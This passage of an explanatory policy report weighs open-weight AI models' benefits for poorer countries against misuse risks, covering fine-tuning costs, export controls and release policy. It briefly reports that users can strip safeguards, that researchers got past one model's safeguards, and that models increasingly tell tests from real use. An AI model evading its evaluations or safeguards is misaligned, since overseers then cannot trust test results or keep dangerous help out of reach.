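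adapted matrix = original matrix + (4,096 × 16 matrix) × (16 × 4,096 matrix)

The two thin matrices contain 65,536 values each, so LoRA trains 131,072 values instead of 16.8 million, or 1 for every 128. This limits the possible corrections, because every row of the full-sized grid has to be a mixture of the same 16 patterns. Such corrections are often enough to adapt a model to a task or a style of answering, but they may not be enough for a language it handles poorly.

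The original weights still have to be in memory during training, but the software can store each one in 4 bits, so one GPU is enough to adapt a small model. The correction is also a small file, so a ministry could keep a single base model and load one correction for farming advice and another for tax questions.

LoRA lowers the cost of training but not of translating data or checking answers, so people become the main cost. Training a model for a full day on the $2-an-hour machine from the earlier example costs $48. At an assumed dollar a sentence, professional translation of a dataset the size of AfriScience-MT's would cost $7,605 for one language. The team also has to find out whether the adapted model is any better. If a fluent speaker needs three minutes to check an answer, 1,000 answers take 50 hours, and the team may have to repeat much of the checking each time it retrains.

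The prices in this example are illustrative, but developers also report that compute is only one of several obstacles. Mozilla asked 1,411 developers about the challenges they face with open models. The most common answer was high infrastructure or compute costs (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%), complex deployment (23%) and a lack of specialized support (22%). Developers who had given up on open models were about as likely to name cost as those who still used them, but more likely to name operational problems.

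The regional results are more useful for judging who gains from open weights:

| Region | Compute costs | Lack of specialized support | No major challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 26% | 16% | 21% |
| Western Europe and Israel | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| South Asia | 28% | 31% | 5% |
| South America | 28% | 23% | 4% |

In the survey, developers in South Asia and South America complained about compute costs only slightly more often than those in North America. But developers in South Asia were almost twice as likely to lack specialized support, and those in North America were at least four times as likely as either other group to report no major challenges. This suggests that access to skilled help is more unequal than the ability to pay for compute, at least among people who already work as developers. The survey can't show how many people never became developers because they couldn't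 afford a machine.

It also has no row for Africa, where much of the argument for open weights as an equalizer has to be tested. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, which gives it a reason to present the obstacles as problems that better tools could fix. That makes its results more believable when they are less favorable to open models, such as its finding that 51% of developers had put open models into production, compared with 63% for closed ones.

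### Do free weights lead back to paid infrastructure?

Critics of the equalizing argument, notably David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, say that free weights leave power with whoever owns the compute. On this view, a company can afford to give a model away because many of the people who adopt it will pay for something else the company or its partners sell.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) applies the argument to China. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, compares open-weight models to the telecom equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries on cheap state credit. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

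Sharma thinks the same thing is beginning to happen with AI. Alibaba gives Qwen away and sells cloud services to people who use it. Moonshot's revenue from hosted access has reportedly tripled since it released K3's weights. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt, launched an Arabic model with it and has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, which showed that Malaysia was exposed to both China and the United States.

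The comparison with telecom equipment is weakest for the weights because users can keep them for good, as Sharma accepts. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and Southeast Asian developers have deliberately built on both American and Chinese models, as Sunbird has in Uganda. Sharma concedes that a ministry able to switch models next quarter "is a shopper, not a loyalty-card-carrying customer." Companies may well hope to draw users into their clouds, but so far there is little evidence that users in poorer countries can't leave.

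Sharma argues more convincingly that users still depend on the developer for the next release. A copy of K3 falls further behind newer models every few months, and China is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models.

Cheaper inference only partly answers the objection, because users still pay the owners of the hardware, who can raise prices again, as DeepSeek did. Better small models are a stronger answer because users can run them without renting hardware. As developers fit more capability into models with 8 or 27 billion weights, schools and clinics can do more on machines they can afford to own. For tasks that small models still do badly, users depend on someone else's data centre.

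Governments can also build shared compute. A national cluster that serves dozens of universities and hospitals stays much busier than a machine in any one of them, which lowers the cost per token. Switzerland used public supercomputers to train its open national model. But such projects still depend on foreign suppliers. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects tracked in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building locally doesn't guarantee control if a foreign company runs the site. A government that owns and operates its cluster still has to buy new chips abroad, but a supplier that stops selling to it can't easily switch off the chips it already has.

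## How is wider access weighed against misuse?

A hospital or a criminal gang that has downloaded a model can keep it whatever the developer or a government later decides. Most of the dispute over open weights and misuse follows from this, and most proposals for limits would also restrict legitimate users such as the hospital.

### The case for limits

Developers cannot recall published weights or monitor their use, and users can remove the safeguards built into a model. Developers also cannot cut off someone running a downloaded copy, whereas a company that hosts a closed model can close the account of a customer who seems to be planning an attack.

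How much this matters depends on what the models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, reviews the evidence. AI companies' own analyses indicate that malicious actors, including groups associated with states, already use AI tools in cyber operations. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An equally capable open-weight model would be more dangerous because users could remove its safeguards.

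The same report calls open-weight models critical for poorer regions to participate in AI. It estimates that adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for "responsible openness" along with fair access to compute and data. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Lopez Conte (2026) argues that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open models to armed and criminal groups outside any state's control.

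In a statement on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for caution about open-weight models, but he does not want to ban them. He calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks publishing the weights has no bearing on that danger. His second worry is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, which he thinks open weights may make more likely. But he argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

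### The case for openness

Amodei was answering Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 companies among its signatories by 2 August. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in an open model that a closed developer might miss. Closed models can also fail or be breached, and if everyone relies on a few of them, each failure affects more people.

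The letter promises access for Americans. Its signatories write about American factories, farms and classrooms, and about keeping the United States ahead. Their points about cost and about not depending on one provider apply equally in Kampala, but they do not discuss the benefits or harms a release could bring there.

Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Which side benefits more probably depends on the field. A software company can fix a flaw within days of a model finding it, although its customers still have to install the fix, while vaccinating a population takes much longer.

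Companies on both sides have a financial stake. Among the letter's signatories, Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that open models run on, and Together AI and Fireworks AI sell hosted access to open models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. But OpenAI and Google also depend on selling closed models, and they signed. Commercial interest is a reason to ask all of these companies for evidence, but it does not predict very well which side a company takes.

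### What a release adds

The most useful test of the evidence is marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to assess it. An analyst chooses a specific threat, such as phishing emails, and works out what attackers can already do and how well existing defences stop them. A spam filter, for example, may catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the open model makes the attack easier or more effective, asks how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to published studies of misuse, they found too little evidence to establish how much risk open models added.

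That was in 2024, and models have since become far more capable. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) describes GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as almost as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos. If the comparison is right, the old finding is weak evidence about current models.

The test is also weak when people apply it to one release at a time, because each new model may add only a little to what the last one made possible. Every release could then pass, even if ten of them together add a great deal. It would be better to fix the baseline at some date, or at least to record how far it has moved. It also matters whether the existing tools have safeguards, because a closed model that refuses a dangerous request doesn't give an attacker the same help as an open one that complies.

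Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that government restrictions on open models would push many users to foreign providers, unapproved tools and smuggled hardware, where nobody can audit what they do. Restriction would then make misuse harder to see without reducing it much, and countries that cannot train their own models would lose one of their main routes to AI.

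Gomes's evidence for this is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of export-controlled Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organizations prohibited. These cases show that people evade controls on chips and chatbots, but they don't show that controls fail to reduce use overall.

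The argument is strongest against a ban on using models that are already public, since copies are easy to make and hide. It is much weaker against a developer's decision to withhold a new model, because users have no copy to move elsewhere unless someone publishes or steals the weights.

### Does access need the most capable weights?

Limits on releasing model weights would harm poorer countries less if they applied only to models that few people there can run. The African-language projects with the best-documented results used models of 32 billion weights or fewer, and the translation model that nearly matched GPT-5.4 had 1.3 billion. A rule against publishing the weights of a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, would not have directly stopped any of this work.

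Small models are often made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a larger one. DeepSeek made six smaller models that imitate R1 this way. If large models were not published, their developers could still distil them and publish the small copies, but outsiders would lose the freedom to do it themselves. A team in Dakar that wanted a small model good at Wolof banking questions would have to wait for a large developer to make one, or use a hosted model's output on whatever terms its owner allowed.

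The open weights of large models also matter to people who never download them, because several hosts can compete to offer the same model. In the humanitarian tests, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded where two small open models failed. The case for wider access therefore depends on releasing some large models, though not necessarily every new model as soon as it is finished.

Model size is also becoming a poor predictor of danger, because small models are getting more capable, which helps attackers as well as clinics. A limit meant to prevent misuse would have to be based on what a model can do, which is harder to measure than how many weights it has.

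### Who can exploit a release, and who suffers?

Hardware costs hold back attackers too, but probably less than they hold back clinics. Hyperstack's cluster for K3 cost $64 an hour, so a group that needed the model for 100 hours would pay $6,400, while a hospital that wanted it available day and night would pay about $47,000 a month. An attacker can also wait for answers, use the large model only for the few tasks that need it, and give up the machine afterwards. A state intelligence service could easily pay either bill. Cost does put the largest models out of reach of a lone amateur with a laptop, which is some protection, since safeguards against biological misuse are largely meant to stop amateurs.

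Releasing a model can harm people who live outside the places that benefit from it. Someone in Europe could use an open model to attack a hospital in Lusaka, and keeping the model from Zambians would not protect that hospital. If the hospital has nobody to install security updates, a model that finds security flaws helps the attacker more than the hospital, even if both can download it freely. Developers in South Asia and South America report a shortage of specialized support, so many places would probably be slow to use open models to improve their defences.

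Open models trail closed ones by months on cybersecurity tasks, which gives defenders some time. A large software company can use a closed model to look for flaws before attackers have a similarly capable model without safeguards. But this head start is most useful to organizations that can act on it. A country with weak defences may benefit more from help with installing fixes and training staff than from limits on the release of model weights. That help would also be useful against attacks that use closed models.

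Poorer countries also have reason to be cautious. A pandemic would do great damage where health systems are weak, and it would threaten even people who have gained little from AI. These people have an interest in both access and limits, but so far others have made most of the decisions about each.

### How the United States has weighed it

The US government considered restricting open weights twice before the latest models were released and decided against it both times. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions and advised the government to monitor the risks. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule known as the AI diffusion framework. It controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights, because the department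 judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. In May 2025, just before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it was rescinding the whole rule, including both the control on closed weights and the exemption for published ones.

By 2026 the US government was prepared to restrict hosted access. According to RANE, the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, days after their release. The order followed a report from Amazon that researchers had got past Mythos 5's safeguards. By 6 July, a bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre had reported that the department had revoked the order. For those few weeks, a paying customer in Nairobi could not use either model, but the order would not have affected anyone running downloaded weights.

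Attention turned to Chinese open weights after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within days, parts of the Trump administration were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The US government also accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3 and threatened investigations and sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Amodei wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation, while the July letter's signatories want them to pursue unlawful copying without restricting distillation itself.

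A ban on American businesses using Chinese models could stop American hosts from offering Qwen or Kimi, even to users the ban doesn't bind, such as a Ugandan non-profit. Depending on its wording, it might also affect Hugging Face, where most people download these models. Users in countries with no say in the policy would then lose hosts and perhaps a download site, while anyone determined to misuse the models could get them elsewhere. Amodei and the letter's signatories largely agree about this kind of ban.

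### How China has weighed it

China has encouraged open weights because developers around the world can improve published models, which partly makes up for American controls on chips, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that when Xi Jinping called for openness in July, he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. That month, regulators discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to limit foreigners' downloads of model weights while still letting them use hosted services, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

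The draft controls that followed on 16 October are milder. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice from the commerce and science ministries, proposes adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Public comments closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the notice, without waiting for the final list.

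The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that a social-media account tied to the state broadcaster CCTV gave three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than two trillion weights, or capability in the world's top ten. It also reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on data the state classes as "core" and restrict models of any size trained on "important" data.

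Publishing the weights of a restricted model would count as an export. A commerce ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that releasing AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, so that a company could report the release and go ahead almost at once. The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches a foreign user:

| Route to the foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
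|---|---|
| API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| Weights newly published | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Deployment on the company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Other local deployment abroad | Export that needs a licence |

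By weight count alone, the thresholds would catch Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model. A small model is very unlikely to cross the line on training compute. Developers estimate that compute with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with 32 billion weights, the size of the larger Sunflower, would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion to train V3, the model it used to build R1. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, which would still take 52 trillion tokens at this size. Most local-language work falls below these thresholds. Gomes objects that they also miss small models modified to do harm.

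Chinese developers have continued to release model weights. Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3 in October, and Moonshot released those of K3.1 Pro in November. The CCTV-linked account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models as open source. Even so, officials could stop granting licences that they now grant automatically. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), writes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

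If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, it would matter a great deal to poorer countries, because the largest open-weight models are Chinese. A clinic could keep using the model it had and Sunbird could go on adapting Qwen 3.5, but both would fall further behind unless American or European companies filled the gap. Google and Meta publish small models, so the loss would be greatest among large models. Governments can prepare by keeping their own copies of the best weights and testing their applications on models from more than one country. This costs little, but it only protects access to models that have already been released.

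### Middle courses

Mandatory testing has the widest support of the options between a ban and unconditional release. Amodei proposes that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models from start-ups and academics would be exempt, which would spare projects like Sunflower. He admits that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

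Testing would also have to be reliable, and Bengio and colleagues report that this is getting harder because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A missed danger is a bigger problem with open weights, because a closed developer that discovers one after release can add a filter or withdraw the model, while the developer of an open model can only warn people. It therefore makes sense to require a wider margin of safety before publishing weights than before offering hosted access. Poorer countries would also need some role in the testing, or they would have to accept other governments' judgement about what they may download.

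Tiered release ties the degree of openness to evidence of safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends opening advanced models only when there is credible evidence that developers or others can effectively mitigate the risks. A developer might first offer a new model through an API, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them once testing and early use had revealed no serious problems. A delay of a few months would do a clinic little harm. The middle stage is the weak point because the weights can leak, as the original LLaMA's did. Approval also tends to favour institutions the developer has heard of, and a dissident can hardly apply safely under their own name.

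Subsidized hosted access would give small users the most capable models without needing their own hardware. Gomes thinks monitored cloud services at reduced prices would keep more activity where someone can audit it, though people determined to evade oversight would still go elsewhere. For a student or a translator, hosted access may well be better than downloading a model. It suits a hospital less, because patients' data has to leave the building, and it is useless to anyone hiding from the government that does the monitoring. The provider can also withdraw access, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

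Gomes would rather leave the weights open and put the controls in the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and an international body loosely modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. Gomes acknowledges difficulties with older chips, large-scale use and civil liberties. The civil liberties problem is serious for the people with the clearest case for open weights, such as dissidents who run a model on a laptop to avoid surveillance and would not want its chip to reveal what it is running.

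Governments could combine these measures by leaving small models alone, requiring tests for the most capable ones, and paying for hosted access to any that fail. But whoever paid would have a say in who received access. China's draft already promises easier technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and a country outside that group would have to seek access elsewhere.
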